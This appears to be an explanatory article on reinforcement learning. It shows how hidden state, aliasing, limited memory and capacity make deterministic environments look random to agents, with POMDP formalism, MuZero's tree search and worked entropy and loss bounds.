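# Why a deterministic environment can look random to a learning agent: hidden state, limited capacity and planning

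## What do "state", "observation" and "random" mean for a learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. The agent acts on an environment, such as a board game, a website or a physical room, and after each action it receives something back, such as a picture, a page of text or a score. Sometimes the same action in what looks like the same situation leads to different results. The environment may contain chance, but this can also happen in an environment that follows fixed rules in every detail, if the agent misses some of the information that determines the result or cannot hold all of it. Telling these cases apart requires a few terms, most of them decades old.

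### States, observations and aliasing

The standard mathematical picture of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build it from a set of states, a set of actions, an expected reward for each action in each state, and a transition function

$$T(s,a,s') = \Pr(s_{t+1}=s' \mid s_t=s,\ a_t=a),$$

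which is the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*. In a deterministic environment every one of these probabilities is 0 or 1. Nothing earlier than the present step appears in the formula, and this is the Markov property: to someone who knows the state, the route by which the environment reached it is of no further help in predicting.

Strictly, a state is everything about the environment that, together with the next action, determines what happens next, or at least the probabilities. A photograph of a ball in flight is not a state, because it doesn't show the ball's speed. A chess diagram is not strictly a state either. A game can end in a draw because a position has recurred, or because too many moves have passed without a capture or a pawn move, and the diagram doesn't show either. For this reason, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) gave MuZero, their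 game-playing program at DeepMind, the last 100 board positions in chess, compared with eight in Go (*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*).

An agent in an MDP sees the state. Most agents outside board games do not, and for them there is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which adds a set of observations and an observation function

$$O(s',a,o) = \Pr(o \mid s',a),$$

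the probability of receiving observation *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*. The observation is what the agent receives at one step. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot in an office building that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of some floor, but not whether the floor is the fourth or the seventh. If it reacts only to its latest observation, it must do the same thing in every corridor that looks the same. Software agents have the same trouble. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of WebArena, a test in which web agents see only the focused tab or the part of a page in view, and have to infer the rest of the site from what they did and saw before.

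Aliasing occurs when two states that behave differently give the agent the same observation. The term comes from Whitehead and Ballard (1990), who called this "perceptual aliasing" in *Active Perception and Reinforcement Learning*. Their simulated robot stacked blocks and attended to only one or two at a time, so two quite different piles could produce the same input. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) treats the problem more fully, using completely deterministic worlds. In one example, an agent moves along a row of positions numbered 0 to 6, with a goal at the right-hand end, and its senses merge positions 2 and 5. A step right from the merged position leads sometimes to position 3 and sometimes to position 6, although each real position has exactly one successor.

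Their definition also covered the reverse case, in which one state of the world gives rise to several internal descriptions. *Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (Chrisman, 1992) narrowed it to situations that look identical but require different responses. For example, a robot that can see only forwards ought to back up if there is a battery charger behind it, but it can't see whether there is one. The condition that the states differ in some way that matters is worth keeping, because confusing two corridors that look alike and lead to the same places does an agent no harm.

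### What an agent can do with its past

An agent that cannot see the state can still remember. Its history is the full record of observations and actions up to now,

$$h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

and the record grows at every step. An agent that knows the rules of its environment does not have to keep all of it. *Anytime Point-Based Approximations for Large POMDPs* (2011) credits Åström (1965) with the result that a probability distribution over the possible states, given the history, can stand in for the history itself. This distribution is the belief state. Once the agent has it, no further detail about the past would improve its knowledge of the present state. The agent can also compute each belief from the one before. After action *a* and observation *o*, the old belief *b* becomes

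$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\,\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The sum combines the old probabilities with the transition function to give the probability of each state after the action. The factor *O* then weights each state by how likely the observation is there, and the denominator rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

A small example from Kaelbling and colleagues illustrates the rule. Four cells lie in a row, and the third is the goal. The agent can tell only whether it is on the goal. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent is equally likely to start in cell 1, 2 or 4, and it moves east. Before it observes anything, the probability that it is in cell 2 is 0.30 (from a successful move out of cell 1), and the probability that it is on the goal is 0.33. It then observes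 that it is not on the goal, which rules that cell out. Dividing the other probabilities by the remaining 0.67 gives 0.10 for cell 1 and 0.45 each for cells 2 and 4. If it moves east again and is still not on the goal, the probability that it is in cell 4 rises to 0.74.

Now suppose that every move succeeds, so the corridor is fully deterministic. The agent still has only a 1/3 probability of seeing the goal after its first step east, because that is the probability that it began in cell 2. If no goal appears, the agent is in cell 2 or cell 4 with equal probability. After a second step east, it either sees the goal or knows that it is in cell 4. The outcomes looked random only because the agent did not know where it had started, and two steps were enough to remove that uncertainty.

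Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent generally needs to track how uncertain it is about the state, rather than keep only the most probable one. Otherwise, a lost agent could not recognise when it would do best to read a map or look for a landmark.

The belief update needs *T* and *O*, and a learning agent starts without them. It is also heavy to compute in large environments. For both reasons Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, start from something more modest, the agent state: whatever limited summary *z* the agent stores and acts on, with a fixed rule for bringing it up to date,

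$$z_{t+1} = \varphi(z_t,\ o_{t+1},\ a_t).$$

The simplest agent state is a window of recent observations and actions, which practitioners call frame stacking. MuZero, for example, takes the last 32 screens and 32 actions as input when it plays Atari video games. A belief state is also an agent state, and an especially good one.

Sinha and Mahajan state two conditions under which an agent loses nothing by keeping only a summary of its history. For each action, the summary must give the same expected reward as the full history would, and the same probabilities for the summary's next value. A window of fixed length may not meet these conditions, because something that happened just before the window may still matter. Two histories that call for different predictions can then end in the same agent state. This is also aliasing, but here the observations differed at some point and the agent didn't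 retain the difference.

### World models and tree search

A world model is a learned function that predicts what follows from an action. In the formulation of *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), it turns the history into a vector of numbers, the latent state, and uses that vector and a proposed action to predict the next latent state, usually with a reward and sometimes with the next observation. The prediction may be a single outcome or a distribution over several. An agent can use the model to choose actions, or it can train on experience the model generates. Developers can also use the model to test an agent's behaviour without running the agent in the real environment.

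An agent can have a world model without a separate part of the program for it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves that one can reconstruct an approximation of the environment from the behaviour of any sufficiently capable agent, even if the agent sees only part of that environment. The proof assumes that the agent performs well on goals defined by the environment's true states, which the agent never observes directly.

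The planning method that matters most for what follows is Monte Carlo tree search. The root of the tree is the present situation, each branch is an action, and each further node is a situation that the model predicts. The search grows the tree one node at a time. In MuZero's version, as Schrittwieser and colleagues describe it, a single round goes like this:

1. Selection. From the root, the search follows the most promising action at each node until it steps off the edge of the tree. "Most promising" means the highest value of

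$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)},$$

where *Q* is the average result so far from that action, *N* counts how often the search has tried it, and *P* is a neural network's initial guess at how good a choice it is. The second term is large for actions that the search has neglected and shrinks as it tries them. The factor *c* is about 1.25 and rises very slowly with the number of visits.

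2. Expansion. The world model takes the last latent state and the chosen action and returns a reward and a new latent state, which becomes a new node.

3. Evaluation. A network estimates the value of the new node, meaning the total reward to expect from there on. (Older versions played the game out at random instead, hence "Monte Carlo".)

4. Backup. The search passes the result back up the path. For each action along it, the search adds up the rewards that followed and the value of the new node, counting later amounts for less by a discount factor. Calling this total *G*, it updates the average to (*N·Q* + *G*)/(*N* + 1) and adds one to *N*.

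MuZero ran 800 such rounds for each move in a board game and 50 for each move in an Atari game, then chose an action with probability proportional to the number of times the search had tried it from the root. Its model returns one next state for each action, so the tree branches only where a player has a choice.

### Three reasons why an outcome may be unpredictable

In chess, it is reasonable to assume that each action leads to a single next state. *Planning in Stochastic Environments with a Learned Model* (Antonoglou et al., 2022), which extends MuZero to handle several possible outcomes, lists three kinds of environment where this assumption limits performance: those that are "inherently stochastic", those that are only "partially observed", and those "so large and complex that they appear stochastic to a finite agent". An agent may be unable to tell these apart from its own experience,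 but they have different remedies.

A face-down card is an example of hidden state. Its identity is fixed, but the player can't work it out by thinking, because the player lacks information that turning the card over would supply. *STORI* (2025), a benchmark for learning in unpredictable environments, treats missing variables of this kind as a source of aliasing that remains however much capacity the agent has to represent what it does see.

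If someone instead shuffles the deck slowly and face up in front of the player, a player with perfect memory could follow the order throughout. There are about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so recording one takes about 226 bits, which is trivial for a computer but far too much for nearly anyone watching a shuffle. To an ordinary player, the next card is as unpredictable as if the shuffle had taken place in another room. This player lacks capacity, which is the memory, parameters and computation that an agent has for representing and predicting its environment. Unpredictability that comes from hidden state or limited capacity is apparent randomness. It would disappear if the agent had the full state and enough capacity to use it.

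Limited memory can have the same effect as hidden state. If a player forgets a card that came up ten tricks ago, the card is still in the history but no longer in the agent state. From then on, the player knows no more about the card than if it were face down.

Intrinsic chance is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent had the full state and unlimited capacity. A die roll is the usual example, but a debatable one. *Laplace's Demon and His Apprentices* describes an imaginary being that knows the exact laws of motion and starting conditions and has unlimited power to calculate. If the laws are deterministic, this being could predict the throw exactly. The roll is therefore a matter of hidden state if "state" includes the spin of the die as it leaves the hand, but chance if the description of the environment stops at the game board. Radioactive decay is a stronger example, at least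 on the standard reading of quantum mechanics.

In practice, people separate inherent randomness from hidden state in whatever way suits the game. In a 2022 blog post with the same title as the paper by Antonoglou and colleagues, Julian Schrittwieser counts "roll of the dice or draw of the cards" as inherent randomness, and says that hidden cards and the unseen parts of a strategy-game map "may also appear stochastic to the agent". But the order of a shuffled deck is fixed before anyone draws from it. If the state is everything that determines what happens next, it includes that order, and drawing a card reveals hidden state just as turning over a hidden card does.

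Yann LeCun's 2022 proposal for autonomous machine intelligence gives a longer list of seven sources of uncertainty, most of which fit the scheme above. It sorts them into aleatoric and epistemic, which *Rethinking aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty* glosses as "relating to chance" and "relating to knowledge". In *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, lecture notes that explain the proposal, Dawid and LeCun (2023) attribute unpredictability to "the stochasticity of reality and limited perception".

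| Source of uncertainty | LeCun's label | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| The world is random in itself | Aleatoric, type 1 | Intrinsic chance |
| The world is deterministic but chaotic, so that tiny unmeasured differences grow | Aleatoric, type 2 | Hidden state |
| The world is deterministic but only partly observable | Aleatoric, type 3 | Hidden state |
| The world is fully observable, but the sensors pick up only part of it | Epistemic, type 1 | Hidden state |
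| The agent's internal representation leaves out something that prediction needs | Epistemic, type 2 | Limited capacity, or poor use of it |
| The world model is not powerful enough to represent the environment | Epistemic, type 3 | Limited capacity |
| The world model has had too little training data | Epistemic, type 4 | None of the three |

Hidden state falls on both sides of LeCun's divide, which seems odd because he stipulates that the world is deterministic. The usual definitions explain why. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* describes aleatoric uncertainty as the part that no model can reduce, because the data are noisy or lack the necessary features. If the agent's input is fixed, uncertainty about a hidden card is aleatoric in this sense. If the agent gets a longer memory or another camera, the same uncertainty may become reducible, even though the environment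 has not changed.

A shortage of training data is a different problem, which more experience fixes. An agent that has tried an action only twice does not yet know what the action does, even if it observes the full state and has more than enough capacity. Aliasing persists however much experience the agent gets, because an agent that cannot tell position 2 from position 5 can step right a million times and will only learn more precisely how often each result occurs.

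## How does a deterministic environment come to look random when part of it is hidden?

Consider a door whose lock runs on a clock that the agent cannot see. The clock counts four ticks and starts again, and the lock releases only on the fourth. The agent pushes the door at every tick. Whenever the door opens, it swings shut and locks again before the next tick, so the agent always faces the same closed door. If 1 stands for a push that opens the door and 0 for a push that fails, the results run

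$$0,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,0,\,0,\,0,\,1,\,\dots$$

This environment is deterministic, but an agent that does not know the tick and keeps no record of its earlier pushes can do no better than predict that each push succeeds with probability 1/4.

### Where the probabilities come from

Write *f*(*s*, *a*) for the one state that follows state *s* and action *a* in a deterministic environment, and suppose that it produces exactly one observation, *g*(*f*(*s*, *a*)). Let *w*(*s* | *o*) be the share of time that the environment spends in state *s*, out of all the moments when the agent receives observation *o*. If the agent chooses its actions by looking at *o* alone, then in the long run it will find that *o′* follows *o* and *a* with frequency

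$$P(o' \mid o,a) = \sum_{s\,:\,g(f(s,a))=o'} w(s \mid o).$$

The sum adds the shares of the hidden states that lead to *o′*. A closed door has four possible hidden states, one for each tick, each with a share of 1/4. Only one leads to an opening.

Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2025), in *Convergence of regularized agent-state-based Q-learning in POMDPs*, derive a more general version, in which any agent state can replace the observation and the environment may also contain chance. They use it to work out what Q-learning converges to. This standard learning algorithm keeps a running estimate of the total reward to expect from each action in each agent state. As long as the agent keeps trying every action in every agent state, the estimates in the variant they study converge to the values that would be correct if these averaged probabilities were the real rules of the environment. A learner in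 front of the door would therefore converge without any sign that its probabilities came from a clock.

In the deterministic corridor, the agent was uncertain only because it did not know where it had started. Bonet (2009), in *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited*, makes the same point about every environment in which both the transitions and the observations are deterministic. In the code-breaking game Mastermind, for example, the secret word never changes and a rule determines the reply to every guess, but a player who doesn't know the word cannot predict the next reply.

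In such an environment, the set of possible states never grows for an agent that knows the rules and remembers what has happened, because each action turns each possible state into exactly one next state and each observation can only rule states out. At the door, the agent begins with four possible ticks. One failed push leaves three, a second leaves two, and after a third the agent knows the tick exactly. If the door opens at any point, the agent also knows the tick. Bonet also notes that the agent can reach only finitely many belief states, whereas a POMDP in general has infinitely many. An agent that starts with no idea of the tick and pushes every time can reach only seven.

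Conversely, *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments* (Armstrong, 2018) proves that for any finite number of turns, every POMDP is equivalent to a deterministic one whose only uncertainty is in its initial state. No agent could tell the two apart by anything it did or observed. For example, a lock that rolls a die at every tick is equivalent to one that reads its results from a hidden list made beforehand by rolling a die. Experience alone can therefore never prove that an environment contains intrinsic chance, but one explanation of that experience can need much less hidden state than another. The clock needs two bits however long the agent pushes, while the list needs about 0.8 more bits for every push.

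The law of total variance separates the two kinds of unpredictability. Variance is the average squared distance of an outcome from its mean. For an outcome that one can express as a number, *STORI* gives the law in this form:

$$\operatorname{Var}[s' \mid o,a] = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\operatorname{Var}[s' \mid s,a]\big] + \operatorname{Var}_s\big[\mathbb{E}[s' \mid s,a]\big].$$

Here *s* ranges over the hidden states compatible with the observation, weighted by their probability given that observation. The left-hand side is the total variance the agent faces. The first term on the right is the average variance within a state, which is intrinsic chance. The second is the variance of the states' average outcomes, which comes entirely from aliasing.

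The law follows from adding its two terms. If *X* is the outcome and *m*(*s*) is its mean in state *s*, the within-state term is E[*X*²] − E[*m*(*s*)²] and the between-state term is E[*m*(*s*)²] − (E[*X*])². In the sum, E[*m*(*s*)²] cancels, leaving E[*X*²] − (E[*X*])², which is the total variance. In a deterministic environment, each state allows only one outcome, so the within-state term is zero and the total variance equals the between-state term.

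For the door, the mean outcome is 0 on three ticks and 1 on the fourth, and the overall mean is 1/4. The variance between states is

$$\tfrac34\left(0-\tfrac14\right)^2 + \tfrac14\left(1-\tfrac14\right)^2 = \tfrac{3}{16} = 0.1875.$$

A lock that opened whenever a four-sided die came up 4 would have the same total variance, all of it within states. Real environments may have both kinds of variance. Suppose the lock still runs on the clock but jams at random one in five of the times it should open.

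| Lock | Variance within states | Variance between states | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Four-sided die | 0.1875 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Clock that sometimes jams | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.16 |

An agent without memory can measure only the last column. To fill in the other two, it would need to know or infer the tick.

### How memory makes the randomness shrink

The agent can infer the tick if it remembers enough of its past results. A convenient measure of what remains unpredictable is Shannon entropy. For an outcome with probabilities *p*(*x*), it is

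$$H = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Without memory, a push at the door has probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, which give 0.811 bits.

If the agent remembers its last result, it can predict the next one better. A quarter of the time the last result is a success, so the next push is certain to fail and its entropy is zero. The other three quarters of the time the last result is a failure, so the next tick is the second, third or fourth in the cycle, and the door opens with probability 1/3. The entropy is then 0.918 bits, which makes the average 0.75 × 0.918 = 0.689 bits.

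An agent that remembers the last two results is uncertain only after two failures in a row. The next tick is then equally likely to be the third or the fourth, which is one bit of uncertainty. This happens half the time, so the average entropy is 0.5 bits. An agent that remembers three results can always predict the next one, because three failures mean that the next push will succeed, and any other record shows when the door last opened.

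| Past results remembered | Average entropy of the next result (bits) | Average remaining variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.811 | 0.1875 |
| 1 | 0.689 | 0.1667 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

The door and the clock are the same in every row, and only the agent's memory differs.

Crutchfield and Feldman (2001), in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed*, studied this effect for sequences in general. One of the five sources of apparent randomness that they list is a run of measurements too short for the observer to tell a system's internal states apart. Let *H*(*L*) be the entropy of a block of *L* consecutive results. They define the apparent entropy rate as

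$$h(L) = H(L) - H(L-1),$$

which is the uncertainty about one result when the observer knows the *L* − 1 results before it. The four rows of the table are therefore *h*(1) to *h*(4). As *L* grows, *h*(*L*) can only fall or stay level, because extra information never increases uncertainty on average. It approaches a limit, the true entropy rate, from above. A window that is too short can thus make a process look more random than it is, but never less.

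Adding up the amounts by which *h*(*L*) exceeds its limit at every length gives what Crutchfield and Feldman call the excess entropy. For any sequence that repeats with period *p*, it equals log₂ *p*. The door has period 4, and 0.811 + 0.689 + 0.5 comes to 2 bits, exactly what it takes to record which of four ticks the clock has reached. An observer who ignores this stored information sees it as noise.

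How badly this distorts an estimate depends on the method. Another method divides the entropy of a whole block by its length, *L*. Crutchfield and Feldman show that even when blocks are long enough to reveal the pattern, this estimate exceeds the true rate by the excess entropy divided by *L*. For blocks of 100 pushes at the door, it gives 0.02 bits per push, although remembering three results is enough to predict the result of every push.

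How quickly an observer finds its place in a repeating pattern depends on the pattern as well as its period. Crutchfield and Feldman compare three sequences of period 5, each with an excess entropy of 2.32 bits. An observer who knows the pattern but not the starting point needs an average of 2.4 observations to locate itself in a repeating 11000, 2.8 in 10000 and 3.2 in 10101. By the same calculation, the four-tick door takes an average of 2.25 pushes.

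Some deterministic sequences can't be fully predicted from any finite window of past symbols. The Thue–Morse sequence starts from a single digit and grows by repeatedly replacing every 0 with 01 and every 1 with 10. By Crutchfield and Feldman's formulas, an observer who sees the last ten digits has 0.167 bits of uncertainty about the next one, and an observer who sees the last hundred has 0.010. This uncertainty shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*L*, where *L* is the number of digits seen, and reaches zero only in the limit. Frame stacking can therefore leave some apparent randomness however many frames it includes.

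### How a hidden clock differs from a die

An agent that pushes at every tick and remembers nothing cannot tell the clock from a lock that rolls a four-sided die. The differences appear when the agent considers more than one push at a time or changes the timing of its pushes.

The die's entropy stays at 0.811 bits whether the agent remembers one past result or a thousand, so memory doesn't help. With the clock, remembering three results is enough for perfect prediction. Memory like this can greatly increase the agent's reward. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) gives an example with deterministic rules. An agent moves along a row of cells, some of which look the same. In every cell, one of two actions earns 1 point and moves the agent a step to the right, while the other loses 1 point and sends it back to the start. The agent can always work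 out its position from its past actions, which lets it earn a discounted total of 10. If it follows a fixed rule based only on its current observation, it can earn at most 4.02.

A simple step counter recovers much of the difference. When the rule could vary with the step number in a repeating cycle, the best cycle of three earned 7.48 and the best cycle of nine earned 9.61, but a cycle of two earned no more than the fixed rule. The counter carries information about the agent's position without measuring it, just as counting ticks would at the door.

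The errors of a predictor without memory also form a pattern over time. If the agent predicts a success rate of 1/4 at every push, its errors (the result minus the prediction) run −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, +0.75 and then repeat. The correlation is −1/3 between errors one, two or three pushes apart, and +1 between errors four pushes apart. If a die decided each result, all of these correlations would be zero.

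This matters when someone uses a model to generate a sequence. To an agent without memory, a world model that gives each push an independent 1/4 chance of success looks correct for every single push. But any four consecutive pushes at the real door include exactly one success, while the model produces exactly one in only 42 per cent of its four-push sequences and none in 32 per cent. Over 100 pushes, the real door opens exactly 25 times, while the model's total has a standard deviation of about 4.3.

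Hidden state can also make errors cluster. For example, a building might have doors that look identical from outside, with a quarter of them permanently unlocked and the rest permanently bolted. The agent picks one at random and keeps pushing it. The success rate over many doors is again 1/4, but at any one door the agent succeeds either every time or never. A model that treats each push as an independent 1/4 chance would understate the spread in the total number of successes, although it overstated the spread for the clock.

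Physicists find the same combination of noise and memory when they simplify a large system. The Mori–Zwanzig formalism rewrites the system's full equations using only the variables of interest. *Problem reduction, renormalization, and memory* explains that the new equations contain a noise term and a memory term, which depends on past values of the remaining variables. The strength of the memory depends on how the noise is correlated over time. Both terms follow from the original equations. Replacing the omitted variables with their averages at a single moment generally gives wrong answers.

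Checking whether neighbouring errors are correlated can miss hidden structure. Crutchfield and Feldman describe a source that repeatedly produces two fair coin flips and then a third digit, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. The observer doesn't know where each group of three begins. Every third digit is determined by the two before it, but knowing only the previous digit doesn't help predict the next, so the regularity appears only in longer blocks.

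Unlike with a fair die, the success rate with the clock also depends on when the agent pushes. An agent that counts ticks and pushes only on the fourth has a success rate of 1. An agent that miscounts by one and always pushes on the third has a success rate of 0, even though both agents see the same closed door before every push and take the same action.

In this example the agent's behaviour has no effect on the clock. It affects which ticks the agent samples. In other environments behaviour changes how often the hidden states occur in the first place. Suppose that a failed push resets the clock to its first tick, and that an agent without memory pushes with probability *q* at each tick and otherwise waits. To get from one tick to the next, it has to wait, so each tick is only 1 − *q* times as common as the one before. The share of pushes that succeed is then

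$$\frac{(1-q)^3}{1+(1-q)+(1-q)^2+(1-q)^3}.$$

An agent that pushes one time in ten succeeds with 21 per cent of its pushes. If it pushes half the time, 7 per cent succeed, and if it pushes at every tick, the door never opens. More broadly, the convergence results of Sinha and colleagues show that when the agent state leaves out something relevant, the values that Q-learning settles on generally depend on how the agent behaved while it was learning. In an ordinary MDP they don't, as long as the agent tried everything often enough.

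A success rate that one agent records can therefore mislead another. Suppose that developers train a world model on the records of the agent that counts correctly, but give the model only the view of the door and the action. The model will learn that pushing always works. The agent used its count to push only on ticks when a push would succeed, but the model never received that count. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows that models which predict only part of what an agent observes are open to this kind of confounding, which can lead to incorrect planning.

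An agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, can create correlations in the agent's own experience that do not hold elsewhere. *Bad Habits* (2023) calls this "policy confounding". Suppose an agent repeats a routine of three one-tick chores followed by a push that happens to fall on the fourth tick. The push succeeds every time without the agent counting ticks, so its experience gives it no reason to keep track of time. If something then delays the agent by one tick, every later push in the routine will fail. Before the delay, the agent's data showed no randomness, even though its observations were just as incomplete.

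### A loss that more data cannot remove

However large a network is and however long it trains, it cannot learn to predict the door from the view of the door alone, and there is an exact lower limit on its loss. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) prove this in *The GUI Is Not the State*, a study of world models that predict the next screen of a phone app. The screen often leaves out something that matters. For instance, someone may copy one of two pieces of text and then open the same blank document. The screen looks the same in both cases, but the result of pressing "paste" depends on which text was copied.

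Suppose two histories, *A* and *B*, end in the same observation, and the agent then takes the same action. Let *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> be the true probability distributions of the next observation after each history, and let π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub> be the proportions in which the two histories occur, which add up to 1. A predictor that receives only the current observation and the action has the same input in both cases, so it must predict the same distribution *q* for both.

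One can score predictions by log loss. If a predictor gave probability *q*(*x*) to the outcome that occurred, it loses −log₂ *q*(*x*) bits. A predictor that gives *q* when the true distribution is *P* loses more on average than one that gives *P*, and the excess is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(P\,\|\,q) = \sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}.$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only if *q* and *P* are the same.

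The proof compares *q* with the mixture of the two true futures, *M* = π<sub>A</sub>*P*<sub>A</sub> + π<sub>B</sub>*P*<sub>B</sub>. For each history, one can split the logarithm of *P*/*q* into the logarithm of *P*/*M* plus the logarithm of *M*/*q*. Averaging over outcomes and over the two histories then gives

$$\sum_{b\in\{A,B\}}\pi_b\,D(P_b\,\|\,q) = \sum_{b\in\{A,B\}}\pi_b\,D(P_b\,\|\,M) + D(M\,\|\,q).$$

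The left-hand side is the average excess loss of the predictor that sees only the observation, compared with one that knows which history occurred. On the right, *q* appears only in *D*(*M* ‖ *q*), which the predictor can reduce to zero by answering *M*. The remaining sum does not depend on *q*, so it is the minimum excess loss. It equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between *P*<sub>A</sub> and *P*<sub>B</sub> with weights π<sub>A</sub> and π<sub>B</sub>. If the two futures differ and both histories occur, at least one future differs from the mixture *M*, so this minimum is greater than zero.

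More parameters and more training data can only bring *q* closer to *M*.

In the copy-and-paste example, suppose that each text is equally likely and that the result of pasting is certain once one knows what the user copied. *P*<sub>A</sub> gives probability 1 to the first text and *P*<sub>B</sub> gives probability 1 to the second, so the mixture gives 1/2 to each. The minimum loss is

$$\tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1/2} + \tfrac12\log_2\frac{1}{1/2} = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

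A predictor that gives one text a higher probability than the other does worse. If it gives 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second, its average loss is 1.74 bits, of which 1 bit is unavoidable and 0.74 comes from overconfidence. A predictor that can name only one outcome will be wrong for at least one of the two histories. Liu and colleagues used this idea to build StateAliasBench, a test made from such pairs.

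When each history determines the outcome and the two histories lead to different outcomes, the limit is the entropy of the weights. For the door, if *A* stands for all histories in which the next tick is the fourth and *B* for all the others, the weights are 1/4 and 3/4, and the minimum loss is 0.811 bits, as in the first row of the memory table. An agent that remembers two results has a minimum loss of 1 bit after two failures and 0 otherwise, which averages to 0.5 bits. If the outcome is still uncertain given each history, the limit is lower. For example, it is 0.53 bits for two equally common histories if an outcome has probability 0.9 after one and 0.1 after the other.

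The limit for a predictor that sees only the table is relative to a predictor that knows the history, but the history may not reveal everything. If a card has lain face down since before the game began, every history leads to the same distribution for that card. The limit is then zero, although the card remains unpredictable. Applying the same proof to two hidden states instead of two histories gives the minimum extra loss compared with a predictor that knows the state, which is again 1 bit for two equally likely cards.

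An agent can often find out what it doesn't know, for example by turning the card over. Liu and colleagues point out that a world model cannot do this in the middle of a prediction. It has to predict the result of the proposed action from the information it already has. If that information is insufficient, its most accurate prediction is a mixture of the possible results.

Liu and colleagues also divide a predictor's total excess loss into two parts, for any kind of input. Let *C* be everything that the predictor receives, including the observation, the action and perhaps a summary of the past. On average, compared with the best possible predictor that has the full history, it loses

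$$\underbrace{I(\text{history};\,o' \mid C)}_{\text{missing information}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D\big(p(\cdot\mid C)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid C)\big)}_{\text{prediction error}}.$$

The missing information is how much the full history would reduce uncertainty about the next observation once *C* is known. It extends the Jensen–Shannon limit to any number of histories. The prediction error is the distance between the predictor's answer and the best answer available from *C*. Supplying the full history reduces the missing information to zero but may not eliminate the prediction error.

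In the door example, a perfectly trained predictor without memory loses 0.811 bits per push, entirely because it is missing information. Another predictor might receive the last three results but still answer 1/4 every time because it has not learned to use them. It loses the same amount, but all of its loss is prediction error. Wang and colleagues count both cases as state aliasing, since their definition includes models that receive their history but do not combine it correctly.

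## Can an environment that is fully visible still look random to a small agent?

The locked door looked random because its clock was out of sight. Now take a ring of 64 lamps, all in plain view, that update together at every tick. Each lamp's next value depends on its own value and those of its two neighbours:

$$\text{next} = \text{left}\ \text{XOR}\ (\text{centre}\ \text{OR}\ \text{right}).$$

Here 1 means on and 0 means off. OR gives 1 if at least one input is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. The lamps follow Rule 30, one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, which are rows of two-valued cells that all update by the same local rule. An agent that sees the ring sees the full state, and the rule is deterministic. The agent can still fail to predict the lamps because it lacks capacity, and this can happen in three different ways.

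A small agent may have too little memory to store the whole pattern. Suppose the starting pattern is random and the agent can store only 63 of the 64 lamps. The lamp just to the right of the missing one then has an unknown left neighbour, so under this rule its next value is equally likely to be on or off, as far as the agent can tell.

A small agent may store the pattern in a form that merges different states. An agent that records only the number of lit lamps can't distinguish a solid block of 32 lit lamps from 32 lit lamps that alternate with dark ones. One tick later, the block has become three lit lamps, while the alternating pattern is unchanged.

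The agent may also have the exact pattern and know the rule, but have too little time to apply it. If it must immediately predict the ring's state 48 ticks ahead, it has to guess, even though the pattern and the rule determine the answer.

### Too little memory for what the agent has seen

More often than not, an environment shows itself piece by piece, and the agent has to remember what it saw, like the player who watches the face-up shuffle. Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, define capacity for this case. If *H*<sub>t</sub> is the history and *U*<sub>t</sub> the agent state, an agent of capacity *c* must satisfy

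$$I(H_t;U_t)\le c,$$

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that the agent state reveals about the history. The agent's error is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the best prediction from the history and the best prediction from the agent state.

Suppose a screen repeatedly shows the same list of 1,000 random bits, one bit at a time. An agent that remembers the whole list predicts every bit from the second pass onwards. An agent with a capacity of 250 bits can carry at most 250 bits of information from one pass to the next, so its error is at least 1 − 250/1,000 = 0.75 bits per symbol. It can reach that minimum by memorising the first 250 bits and ignoring the others. If it keeps the latest 250 bits instead, it predicts nothing, because it drops each bit long before that bit is shown again.

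Kumar and colleagues divide the error in the same way. "Implasticity" is useful information in a new observation that the agent fails to take in, and "forgetting" is useful information that it had but discarded. The error is all implasticity for the agent that stores the first 250 bits and all forgetting for the one with the window.

A limited memory can also make an unchanging world seem to change. An agent with the full history learns nothing new when the list is shown a second time, but for an agent that has lost most of that history, the forgotten bits are new on every pass. Kumar and colleagues therefore define non-stationarity relative to an agent, requiring that the next observation keep supplying information about the future that the agent state lacks. They want test environments in which extra capacity always reduces error, with the error falling in proportion to 1/*c*<sup>k</sup>,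 where *c* is capacity. For *k* = 1, cutting the error tenfold takes ten times the capacity.

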